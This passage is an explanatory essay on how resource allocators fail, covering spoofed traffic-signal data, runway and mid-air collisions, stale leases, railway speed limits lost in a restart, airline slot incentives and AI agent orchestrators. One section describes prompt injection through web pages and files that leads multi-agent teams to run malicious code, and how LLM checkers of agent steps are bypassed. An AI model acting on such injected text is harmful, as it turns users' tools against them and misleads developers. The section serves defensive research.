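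A conflict monitor would not have intervened, because I-SIG never showed conflicting greens and kept each green within its permitted length. For the same reason, the attack caused delays rather than collisions. These results come from simulations of an early system, so they do not show how today's signals would respond.

### Checking reports against the road

Roadside cameras and other sensors can check a car's reported position. But they typically cover only about 100 metres, while the radios reach more than 300, so an attacker can claim to be somewhere beyond the sensors' range.

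In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues extend the check with a model of how drivers follow one another. The detector starts with the cars the sensors can detect, estimates where the cars behind them should be, and gives a high suspicion score to any car whose report differs greatly from the estimate. It then recalculates the signal plan without the most suspicious cars to test whether their reports caused the extra delay.

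In simulations, the detector caught at least 95% of the two attacks on I-SIG, with false alarms in up to 7% of cases. When every car had a radio, it caught all the attacks and raised no false alarms. False alarms could be a serious problem when only some cars have radios, because attacks are presumably rare. If one check in 1,000 involved an attack, rates of 95% and 7% would produce about 74 false alarms for every attack caught, so an operator who automatically banned every suspect would mostly ban honest drivers.

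Waiting a few seconds improves the detector's results, because cars without radios come into view and it can work out where they were earlier. This delay is acceptable for I-SIG because the jams took about 18 minutes to build up. At Dresner and Stone's junction, a car could cross on a bad grant during those few seconds.

Cars can make similar checks themselves. In *Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control*, Keijzer, Jarmolowitz and Ferrari (2021) propose that each car compare the commands it receives from the car ahead with that car's measured movement. They prove that the method raises no false alarms as long as sensor noise and other errors stay within known limits. But because the detector has to allow for those errors, it can miss a small enough falsehood.

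### A supervisor that allows for false readings

Even a slightly false sensor reading can be dangerous at an automated intersection. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, 2016) studies a central supervisor that tells cars which speeds are safe. The paper's detector uses each car's last reading and speed to predict where the car could be. It adds up any differences between prediction and reading that exceed a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms.

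In the example, two cars approach on different roads. At each step, a car moves forward one or three units, depending on its chosen speed, and small disturbances such as a slope may carry it up to one unit further.

1. After the first step, the second car is at position 4, but an attacker changes the reading to 5.
2. The detector raises no alarm, because a disturbance really could have carried the car to 5.
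3. The supervisor therefore treats the second car as further ahead than it is, and permits both cars to travel slowly.
4. From their true positions, travelling slowly may put them on course for a collision that no later command can prevent.

Ghafouri and Koutsoukos call the last situation a deadlock. Cars in their model can't stop, so having no safe command left means a crash.

The resilient supervisor assumes that no attack lasts longer than a known number of steps, *T*, so the current reading and the one from *T* steps ago can't both be false. It works out which positions could have followed from the older reading, given the commands since then, and adds the current reading as another possibility. The true position must be among these. Other information, such as the previous estimate, narrows the range further.

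The supervisor permits only commands that are safe for every remaining possibility. In the example, the second car could be at 4 or 5, so the supervisor no longer lets both cars travel slowly. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos prove that the cars never collide, that they all eventually cross, and that the supervisor forbids no more than necessary.

The proof holds only if disturbances stay within known limits and the attack lasts no longer than *T*. A larger *T* protects against longer attacks, but the supervisor must then allow for more possible positions, which leaves fewer safe commands. In the example, once *T* reaches four steps, the supervisor has to hold both cars to their first choice of speeds until they have crossed.

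The proof also assumes that the supervisor has each car's true starting position. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos consider this reasonable because other equipment can detect cars as they arrive. Without those true positions, an attacker could hide a real car or add what they call a "zombie", a car that does not exist. The parked car in the I-SIG attack is effectively a zombie because it reports being in traffic. The resilient supervisor's guarantee would therefore not cover that attack unless a camera or road sensor confirmed each arrival.

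### When an orchestrator acts on hostile text

An attacker can use web pages, emails and files to give an AI orchestrator false information in the form of instructions. A worker may read a hostile page and include some of its text in an honest report. The orchestrator then acts on that text by calling another agent with wider powers, without ever reading the page itself. Like car B in Gaber and colleagues' simulation, the orchestrator is responding to a genuine message from a member of its own team.

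In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested several frameworks for running teams of agents. When the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, hostile web content led the teams to run malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The attacks could succeed even when individual agents resisted hostile instructions or refused harmful tasks. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but testing each agent separately would still not reveal weaknesses in how agents pass work to one another.

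One possible defence is to have another language model check whether each step serves the user's original goal. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2025) describes ways around such checks that worked even when advanced models did the checking. The checker often can't see everything that led to a step, and a harmful step can look like a reasonable part of the job.

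Their alternative, ControlValve, sets out which agents may call which others, and in what order, and blocks any call outside that plan. It works rather like the conflict monitor's circuit board. In the earlier audit of 200 files, the plan could allow agents only to list files, read them and report, so text hidden in a file could not make the orchestrator start an agent that sends email. However, the plan may also block a useful step that nobody expected.

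Agents can produce a false result without exceeding their permissions. If file 57 contains a convincing note that another program has already checked the user's login, the worker may report that the file is safe. The orchestrator then passes the mistake on to the developer.

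## How can a working allocator grant the wrong thing?

An allocator can issue a dangerous grant without breaking down or being attacked. It may overlook a grant already in force, or drop a condition that should go with a new one. Agents may also act on expired grants, or get better grants by giving the allocator false information.

### Two clearances for one runway

On the night of 22 March 2026, a controller at New York's LaGuardia Airport cleared an Air Canada Express jet to land on runway 4. Two minutes later the same controller cleared a fire truck to cross that runway. The jet hit the truck. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

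The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents. Its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events but not the causes.

| Time | Jet | Truck and controller |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | Five miles from the runway | Controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:35:47 | Approaching | Another transmission drowns out the fire crews' first call |
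| 23:36:51 | 87 metres up | Red warning lights come on at the crossing |
| 23:37:04 | 40 metres up | Controller clears the truck to cross |
| 23:37:07 | 27 metres up | Crew repeats the clearance and the truck moves off |
| Just after 23:37:12 | About to land | Controller first tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:17 | Main wheels touch down | Truck is past the holding line at 39 km/h |
| 23:37:20 | Starts braking | Controller repeats the call to stop |
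| 23:37:21 | Braking | Red lights go out |
| About 23:37:24 | Hits the truck | Truck is on the runway |

Two controllers were on duty, which was normal for that shift. One was coordinating the response to an emergency on another aircraft, so the other was giving instructions on both the tower and ground frequencies. Delays had also pushed late-evening traffic to more than double the scheduled level, according to *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (Funk, 2026).

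One person issued both clearances, so the conflict should have been easy to notice. The airport's automatic alarm compares the positions of aircraft and vehicles, not their clearances. None of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, a device that broadcasts a vehicle's identity and position. They were so close together that the radar kept merging them, and the tower display showed two targets instead of seven. The system couldn't predict where the truck was going, so it gave no alarm.

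The red lights worked because they depend only on the aircraft's position. They had been on for 13 seconds when the controller cleared the truck, and they stayed on until the truck reached the edge of the runway. By design, they go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing. John Cox, a former airline pilot quoted by Newsday (2026), said the truck should never have entered while the lights were on, whatever the controller had said. Jeff Guzzetti, another safety expert, said darkness and wet pavement may have made the lights hard to see.

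The call to stop was ambiguous. The controller had just been speaking to another aircraft, and a firefighter in the truck heard "stop stop stop" without knowing who it was for. The firefighter understood that it was for the truck on hearing "Truck 1", then noticed that the truck was already on the runway.

Cox doubts that the truck could have stopped even if the driver had braked at the first call, because it reached 47 km/h. But it reached that speed only around the time of the second call. When the jet touched down, the truck was doing 39 km/h and, judging from the NTSB's figures, was still about 65 metres from the runway. If the driver had taken a second and a half to react and then slowed by three metres per second every second, the truck would have stopped in about 35 metres. By the second call, it would have needed 47 metres and had little more than 30 left. On these assumptions, the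 driver lost the chance to stop in time because of the confusion over who should stop.

The NTSB has established the two clearances, the missing transponders, the silent alarm and the lit signals, but it has not yet explained why the controller issued the second clearance or why the crew drove past the lights. According to Michigan Public (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the board has often raised concerns about fatigue on overnight shifts but had no indication that it was a factor here. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the FAA was seeking in August to dismiss two other controllers who had gone home early that night. Funk's *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* reports that they left about an hour early. Whether their presence would have prevented the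 collision is unknown.

In May 2025, the FAA urged airports with this kind of surveillance system to fit transponders to their vehicles, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. CBS News' *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders* reports that the Port Authority, which operates LaGuardia, announced after the crash that it would do so. Transponders might have helped only a little that night. A truck waiting behind the line is not in conflict with anything, so an alarm based on movement would probably not have sounded until after 23:37:07, and the controller noticed the danger within about eight seconds of that.

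### When a valid grant goes stale

The truck's clearance was wrong from the start. A grant can also be correct when the allocator issues it and become dangerous later. Suppose two programs, A and B, both need to update the same file:

1. The allocator gives A a 30-second lease, numbered 33. A reads the file.
2. Five seconds later, A freezes for 40 seconds.
3. The lease expires at 30 seconds, and the allocator gives B lease 34.
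4. B reads the file, changes it and saves it.
5. At 45 seconds A wakes up, unaware that any time has passed, and saves its own version. B's changes are gone.

The allocator worked correctly and never had two leases in force at once. Kleppmann (2016) explains that such freezes are normal in computing. For example, a program may halt while it reclaims unused memory, and these halts have occasionally lasted minutes. Checking the clock just before saving doesn't solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the save. Even if the program doesn't freeze, the network can delay its messages, as in one incident at GitHub where data was held up for about 90 seconds. AI workers waiting for a usage limit to reset or for a person's approval can pause for hours, which is longer than almost any lease would last.

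Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the allocator issues a lease. The agent attaches its number to every request, and the resource rejects any number lower than the highest it has received, so the check doesn't depend on any clock being right. In the example, the file store has already accepted a change with number 34, so it rejects A's change with number 33.

The store has to check the number on reads as well as saves. Suppose A wakes after B has read the file but before B has saved it. If the store checks only saves, it has no record of 34 yet, so it accepts A's change, and B then overwrites it. This is why Kleppmann wants tokens on every access to the resource. The allocator must also keep its last number through a restart, or it may issue 33 twice. And if a lease covers both a database and an email account, the token protects only the one that checks it.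 A frozen worker could wake, have its database change refused, and still email the customer about it.

These precautions are worth the trouble only when double use does real damage. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent errors from locks that only save effort. If two workers audit the same file by accident, the developer pays for an extra audit, so a lease without tokens is good enough.

A road junction can't check a token, so if a driver agent freezes, misses its four-second reservation and then drives in, nothing in the road will stop it. A barrier or signal could act as the gatekeeper, but it has to decide earlier than a file store does, because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs a few dozen metres to stop. A file store can reject a request at the last moment and leave no trace of it, but a car refused too late stops inside the junction, where it is an obstacle. LaGuardia's runway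 lights are close to a fencing check because they respond to traffic on the runway rather than to the controller's instructions, but they can only warn.

### Speed limits that vanished in a restart

An allocator can also issue a grant to the right agent at the right time but leave out a condition. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, each train receives a radio message that permits it to move and sets its maximum speed. A screen in the cab shows the speed, and the train's equipment enforces it. The line has no trackside signs for temporary limits.

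On the evening of 19 October 2017, the line's central computer restarted, as its designers had programmed it to do whenever it detected conflicting permissions. A train had just requested a stretch of track that was now assigned to another train. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each one erased the temporary speed limits from the computer's memory, and a second system, called GEST, was supposed to send them again.

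This time GEST did not. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considers a corrupted database the probable reason, but could not confirm this because staff overwrote the logs while restoring the service (*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, 2019).

Before trains could run again, signallers had to compare the limits on their display with a printed list. But the part of GEST that sent the limits also updated the display. When it failed, the display kept showing the information from before the restart, with all seven limits in place and marked by green flags. The same fault also enabled the button for resuming the service, which should have been unavailable.

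Four trains ran without the limits the next morning. Drivers had to know the limits from weekly notices, yet the first three reported nothing. The fourth driver passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h and then reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt, but the limit was there to give people at a level crossing enough warning. If they first saw a train when it was 200 metres away, they would have 24 seconds to get clear if it was travelling at 30 km/h, but only nine if it was travelling at 80 km/h.

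The designers had counted on the signallers' check to make the system safe enough. In practice the check had little value, because one fault could both remove the limits and hide their absence. The beta-factor model describes the same problem with backup machines. Two other clues were that the flags had all reappeared at once instead of one by one, and that an error message had appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. The signallers' instructions did not require them to watch the flags return, and the user manual did not mention the error.

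A French high-speed line with similar equipment avoided the problem almost by accident. Its signallers had no GEST terminal of their own, so the engineers changed the central computer to keep the limits in permanent memory. The supplier could have made the same change in Wales but thought it unnecessary, because the signallers there checked the display.

To restore the service, staff typed the limits in again and ran a test train along the line at low speed while its driver confirmed that each limit appeared in the cab. This was a better check than the display because it tested what a train received. Repeating it after every restart would have been slow, and RAIB recommended a technical solution that didn't rely on signallers to verify the limits.

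### What language-model orchestrators get wrong

An orchestrator has to interpret the job as well as divide it up, so it can misallocate in more ways than the railway computer, which never had to work out what a train was for.

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four teams of agents, each with GPT-4o as its orchestrator, for research, programming, web browsing and answering questions from stored documents. They ran the teams on standard tests, read the failures and attributed each one either to the orchestrator, for planning badly or choosing the wrong worker, or to a worker, for misusing its tools. On average, they attributed 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator. The share was highest, at 79%, in the team that searched documents, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Some orchestrators lost track of the task, then kept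 repeating steps or stopped too early.

An orchestrator can cause twice as many failures as the workers without being more error-prone, because it may make more decisions. Suppose it makes two decisions for each action a worker takes, one to choose the worker and one to judge the result. If every decision and action were equally likely to go wrong, the orchestrator would cause two-thirds of the failures, very close to what Zhu and colleagues found. They also point out that an orchestrator often works around a worker's mistake. If it later gets confused, the failure counts against the orchestrator even though the worker started it. Their account gives percentages but no count of failures, so it is hard to tell how much chance affected the results.

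A second experiment supports their point about workers' mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured how uncertain an orchestrator was about which worker to choose next, and fitted a curve to the rises and falls in that uncertainty. When they replaced the workers' reports with clean, correct evidence, the initial size of the swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore seems to come from the workers' reports, and better workers might make the same orchestrator look more competent.

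Their main benchmark used 679 artificial tasks, each with up to 20 steps and a choice of seven workers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the most individual steps right, at 60.8%, but completed only 29.3% of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most, at 44.1%. Since the workers all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, some of these failures were probably beyond any orchestrator's control.

More reasoning did not help GPT-5, which got 25.1% of steps right on a high reasoning setting and 30.2% on a low one. The low setting also used about 69% less text. Zhu and colleagues think that a long chain of reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may not have this weakness.

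*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what went wrong instead of who was to blame. Experts studied 150 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 types of failure in three categories. When they labelled the same records separately, their labels agreed closely. The researchers then used a language model, which they had checked against human labels, to help extend the analysis to more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. The last column below applies each category's most common type to the audit of 200 files.

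| Category | Share of failures | Most common type | What it could look like in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating a finished step | A second worker audits file 57 |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning | The orchestrator decides that file 57 needs a security specialist, then sends it to a test runner |
| Checking the result | 24% | Approving a wrong result | A checker accepts an incomplete list of files |

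Repeating a finished step, a wasteful grant by the definitions used here, was the most common type of failure, at about 16% of the total. The next most common were acting against the agent's own reasoning (about 13%) and failing to recognize when to stop (about 12%). These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often teams fail. Some of the seven frameworks also have no central orchestrator.

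Neither study has a category for the mistake at LaGuardia, in which the allocator lets two agents use one resource at the same time. Many of the test tasks also gave workers few chances to conflict. It is therefore unknown how often an orchestrator lets two workers edit the same file, and the question matters more as teams get larger.

### Why airlines kept quiet about cancelled flights

An allocator that makes no mistakes can still misallocate if its information is wrong. An attacker may send it false data to cause harm, but legitimate users also do this when honesty would put them at a disadvantage. US airlines once had this kind of reason to withhold information from the FAA.

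When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA can run a ground delay programme, which assigns each incoming flight a landing slot and holds the flight at its departure airport until it can arrive on time for that slot. Until the late 1990s, the FAA ordered the flights using the airlines' latest information. An airline that reported a cancellation before the FAA assigned the slots received no slot for that flight, but an airline that waited until afterwards could give the slot to another of its own flights. Airlines were also worse off if they reported a delay, because the FAA then gave the flight a later slot, which added to the delay it already had.

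Suppose Red Airlines has flights due at 9:00 and 9:10, and Blue Airlines has one due at 9:05. A storm leaves only three slots, at 9:10, 9:30 and 9:50, and Red has decided to cancel its 9:00 flight.

If Red tells the FAA about its cancelled flight at once, Blue's flight gets the 9:10 slot and Red's second flight gets 9:30, which makes it 20 minutes late. If Red waits, the cancelled flight gets 9:10, Blue's flight gets 9:30 and Red's second flight gets 9:50. Red then announces the cancellation and moves its second flight to 9:10, so it lands on time. The total delay is 25 minutes in both cases, but when Red waits, Blue's flight is delayed by all 25 minutes instead of five.

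In 1998 the FAA began using two rules it had developed with the airlines. The first, ration-by-schedule, assigns slots according to the original timetable and lets an airline keep the slot of a flight it cancels. Red can now report the cancellation immediately and still use the 9:10 slot for its second flight. Blue is no better off than when Red kept quiet. The FAA gets the information sooner because it no longer penalises airlines for providing it.

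The second rule, compression, deals with slots that their owners can't use. Suppose a fault prevents Red's second flight from arriving before 9:25. Red owns the slots at 9:10 and 9:50, but the first is too early. Compression moves Blue from 9:30 to 9:10 and gives Red the 9:30 slot.

| Situation | 9:10 | 9:30 | 9:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, Red reports at once | Blue | Red's second flight | Empty |
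| Old rule, Red waits | Red's second flight | Blue | Empty |
| Ration-by-schedule, Red reports at once | Red's second flight | Blue | Empty |
| Red's second flight is late, no compression | Empty | Blue | Red's second flight |
| Red's second flight is late, with compression | Blue | Red's second flight | Empty |

Both airlines land 20 minutes earlier than they would without compression. In *Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs*, Thomas Vossen and Michael Ball (2006) describe compression as a form of barter, with the FAA as the go-between. Red gets the better slot only if it admits that it can't use the one at 9:10, so it has a reason to be honest.

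Those who report to an allocator don't always benefit from being honest. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) shows that rewarding airlines for honest reports can conflict with efficiency, where an allocation is efficient if no flight could get a better slot without another getting a worse one. The FAA's method did not meet all of the paper's conditions for honest reporting, and the paper proposes alternatives that come closer. The results also help to explain why the FAA doesn't ask airlines how much each delay would cost them, since every airline would have a reason to exaggerate if a high figure brought an earlier slot.

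### When is honesty the best policy?

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no agent can get a better result by lying, whatever the others report. A rule can achieve this by ignoring the reports that agents would want to falsify, as ration-by-schedule does when it relies on a timetable published before the storm. The allocator then can't respond to later changes, such as a flight becoming urgent.

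Payments let the allocator use what agents say a slot is worth to them. Suppose three agents want the same slot, which is worth £10 to the first, £7 to the second and £4 to the third. Each states a value, and the agent with the highest wins and pays the second-highest. If all three are honest, the first agent wins and pays £7, gaining £3. The second could win by claiming £12, but would then pay £10 for something worth £7. The first has no reason to claim less than £10, because its own figure affects whether it wins but not what it pays. With many slots, this becomes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

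This works only if the agents can pay, they do not collude, and the allocator finds the best allocation exactly. For example, if the first two agents secretly agree that the second will claim nothing, the first gets the slot for £4. A shortcut that saves computing time, such as I-SIG's two-stage planning, can make lying profitable again.

Without payments, the allocator has fewer options. If agents can have any preferences over three or more outcomes, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a strategy-proof rule must either rule out some outcomes or always follow one agent's wishes. Allocating slots is easier because each agent usually cares only about its own slot. The agents can then choose in a random order, and none gains by choosing anything but the best slot left. However, a random order ignores urgency, so an agent with a trivial errand may choose before an ambulance.

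Payments based on stated values don't reveal whether a car is where it claims to be. For facts like that, the allocator needs sensors or a penalty. At a first-come-first-served junction, a car could gain by booking before it knows when it will arrive and cancelling later if necessary. A small charge for unused bookings would discourage this, but it would also punish a car that missed its slot because it had stopped for a pedestrian.

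AI agents may not tell the truth even when honesty is their best strategy. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions among language models from the GPT-4 family. Honesty was the best strategy both when the models submitted a single sealed bid and when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in. The models came closer to that strategy when the price rose step by step, as people do. Prompting them to consider whether they could gain by changing their bid improved their play considerably, but changing the language or currency made little difference.

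Newer models may reason better about such rules, which would help with a strategy-proof allocator but could make them better at exploiting any other kind. There seem to be no published tests of AI agents under slot rules like the FAA's. An operator who wants honest reports from a fleet should test the agents with the actual rule, including cases where lying would benefit an agent.

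## Would allocation without a centre be safer?

Removing the central allocator removes one thing that can fail, but the agents still need a way to avoid using the same resource at once. They can follow the same fixed rules, bid for work, or use one of several allocators that share a record.

### Rules without an allocator

Dresner and Stone also helped to design a junction that has no manager. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, proposed it for small junctions where a manager would cost too much. The cars broadcast their plans and use the same rules to work out who goes first:

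1. Within 75 metres of the junction, a car broadcasts a claim with its lane, its turn, and the times at which it will enter and leave. It keeps repeating the claim until it has crossed.
2. A car stopped at the line has priority over cars that are still moving. If two moving cars have conflicting claims, the one that will leave the junction first has priority.
3. If two stopped cars conflict, the one on the right goes first, then the one that isn't turning. If that doesn't settle it, the car with the lower identification number goes first.
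4. A car whose claim loses has to make a new one. No car may enter until it has broadcast a claim for at least 0.4 seconds.

The identification numbers prevent the kind of deadlock that Hasan and BusiReddyGari found among language models sharing forks, because even identical cars have different numbers.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated a junction with no central manager and one lane in each direction. Below 0.2 cars a second, there was almost no delay, compared with about three seconds at a four-way stop and 18 at a traffic light. Above about 0.4 cars a second, queues formed, and the researchers recommend a managed junction for that much traffic.

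An allocator outage cannot close this junction, but lost messages are more dangerous here than at a managed one. A car drives in if it receives no competing claim, whereas at a managed junction a car stays out if it receives no reply. In half-hour simulations, the junction worked normally when fewer than 40% of messages were lost. Collisions occurred in five of 1,200 runs with losses of 40% to 60%, and in seven of 200 runs with losses of 70%.

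The protocol can tolerate so many lost messages because each car repeats its claim. Suppose a car broadcasts its claim ten times before entering, and each message has a separate 40% chance of being lost. Another car would miss all ten about once in 9,500 times. If the chance of loss were 70%, it would miss all ten about once in 35 times. But a broken radio, or a lorry blocking the signal, could stop all ten at once, just as a shared fault can disable both a machine and its backup.

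Besides sharing a radio channel, the cars all need the same list of which paths are safe to use together, so a mistake in that list could cause crashes even if every car followed the rules. A moving car can also jump the queue by claiming to have stopped. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest random checks to discourage this.

They also suggest that a car could use both systems. At a junction it has never used before, it would try to contact a manager and follow the peer-to-peer rules if it got no reply. This fallback would be dangerous in a partial outage, when other cars are still crossing on reservations.

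### Bidding for work

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network could distribute tasks by bidding. A computer with a task to hand out becomes that task's manager and announces the task, the equipment a bidder needs and a deadline for bids. Idle computers that qualify compare announcements and bid for the task that suits them best. The manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder, which can then divide the task and invite bids for the parts.

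Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicles over a large area. Computers that process data need sensors spread widely around them, while each sensor works best with a nearby computer. Bidding lets both sides choose by their own criteria, so no central planner has to know everything about both.

Any computer can be a manager, a bidder or both, so no single failure stops all the bidding. A late bid does little harm, since at worst the manager chooses a less suitable bidder. But each task still has one manager, and if that manager crashes, the winning bidder may finish the work and have nowhere to send the result. In the earlier audit of 200 files, the computer that first announced the job would still be a single point of failure.

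Bidding also decides only who does a task, not who may use a shared resource, so two managers could award tasks that change the same file. Giving each file its own manager can prevent this, but that manager is then a central allocator for the file. Junction auctions need one too. Zhong and colleagues describe designs in which cars bid for priority and an ambulance has an almost unlimited budget, but something still has to compare the bids and announce the winner. The benefit, as with Dresner and Stone's separate junction managers, is that faults stay local.

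### Several allocators and one record

Drone traffic shows what happens when competing companies each run an allocator for the same airspace. In the United States, companies called service suppliers plan drone flights and exchange the plans with one another. In July 2024 the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to use this approach in shared airspace near Dallas. A technical standard, ASTM F3548, sets out how suppliers avoid conflicting plans:

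1. A supplier describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. It asks a shared record which other suppliers have flights that might overlap. The record holds a rough outline of each flight and the name of its supplier, but not the full plan.
3. The supplier gets the full plans directly from the others, along with a code for the current version of each plan, and checks for conflicts.
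4. It submits its own flight to the record with all those codes. If a code is missing or out of date, the record rejects the flight and the supplier has to check again.

If two suppliers plan flights through the same block of air at the same moment, the record accepts the plan that arrives first. It rejects the second because that supplier doesn't have the code for the first flight.

The suppliers make most decisions, but they all depend on the record. Several organisations can each run a copy, and a majority of the copies must agree on each change, so the record can survive the loss of one. If a shared bug stopped every copy, suppliers could still supervise flights they had already planned, but none could safely add or change one. The record can therefore be a single point of failure for new flights, though a smaller one than a central allocator, because it does less and flights in progress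 don't need it at every moment.

The suppliers also rely on a common service for the access tokens that identify them to one another. If one supplier stops responding, the others can't get the codes for its flights, which could block the airspace around those flights. The standard therefore has a procedure for declaring a supplier down, so that the others can plan around its flights.

Europe has a similar system called U-space, whose rules have applied since January 2023. Competing providers authorise flights and handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive, as at Dresner and Stone's junction. Every provider also needs a common information service, which distributes the boundaries of the airspace and any restrictions on its use. A country can appoint a single organisation to run this service. If that organisation distributed an outdated map, all the providers could authorise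 flights through closed airspace, and a drone operator could not avoid the error by switching providers.

### Two allocators and one runway slot

Separate allocators also have to decide what to do when they can't reach each other. Suppose two allocators, North and South, both assign landing slots for one runway. They normally confirm every grant with each other, but their link fails at 9:50, when the 10:00 slot is still free. Aircraft A can ask only North for the slot, and aircraft B can ask only South.

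| Rule while the link is down | A and B both ask | Only B asks |
|---|---|---|
| Either allocator may grant the slot | Both get the same slot | B gets the slot |
| Neither may grant it | The slot goes unused | The slot goes unused |
| Only North may grant it | A gets the slot and B waits | The slot goes unused |

A cleverer program can't avoid this choice, because South receives the same information whether or not North has given the slot to A. South must either always accept B and sometimes create a conflict, or refuse B even when the slot is free. Waiting helps only if the link returns before 10:00. More generally, when a network failure divides a system, the system can't guarantee both consistent records and an answer to every request. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed this limit, known as the CAP theorem, in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002.

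The allocators could divide the slots in advance. If the runway has 12 slots an hour, each allocator could own six and grant them without consulting the other. This is safe, but it wastes slots when demand is uneven. If ten aircraft ask North and two ask South, four aircraft wait while four slots go unused.

A single central allocator has the same problem. An aircraft that can't reach it gets no slot, even if one is free, so adopting a central design in effect means deciding in advance to refuse requests rather than risk conflicts. The same is true of the shared drone record, because a supplier that can't reach a majority of the record's copies can't add a flight. Refusal is less suitable for a drone already in the air, or where double use would only waste effort, as in the file audit.

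### Two authorities at Überlingen

Adding a second authority can make a system more dangerous if the agents don't know which one to obey. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One Swiss controller was responsible for both, and was also guiding a third aircraft from another workstation. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. A German controller received a warning on a neighbouring system but couldn't reach the Swiss controller.

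Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works without a central allocator. The computers on the two aircraft exchange signals and, if a collision is likely, coordinate instructions for one to climb and the other to descend. This protects the aircraft only if both crews comply.

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | | |
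| 21:34:54 | | Pilot in command orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | | TCAS instruction: climb | TCAS instruction: descend |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Keeps descending | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | Busy at the other workstation | | Crew reports the TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS instruction: climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

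Either authority alone would probably have prevented the collision. The investigators concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. And if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed.

Each crew was following its own company's procedures. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual followed US guidance, which put TCAS first. According to Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, international rules didn't settle which took priority. That hadn't changed after a similar conflict in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided.

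MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that in November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The German investigators reasoned that TCAS gives such an instruction only when other protections have failed, and that there may be no time to consult the controller. Much of the rule's value comes from having both crews follow the same system, so TCAS doesn't have to be right more often than controllers for the rule to help.

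### AI teams with and without a centre

Researchers have begun to compare central and decentralised teams of AI agents directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task set in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), giving each design the same computing budget. The six task sets included financial analysis, web research, programming and a planning game.

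| Design | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Workers that don't communicate | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate and vote | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with some messages between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the records of each run. It doesn't count wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence for an orchestrator than it seems. The workers that didn't communicate failed 63% of their tasks, compared with 53.4% for a single agent, which is about 1.2 times as many failures, not 17 times. After accounting for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between the amplification figure and success.

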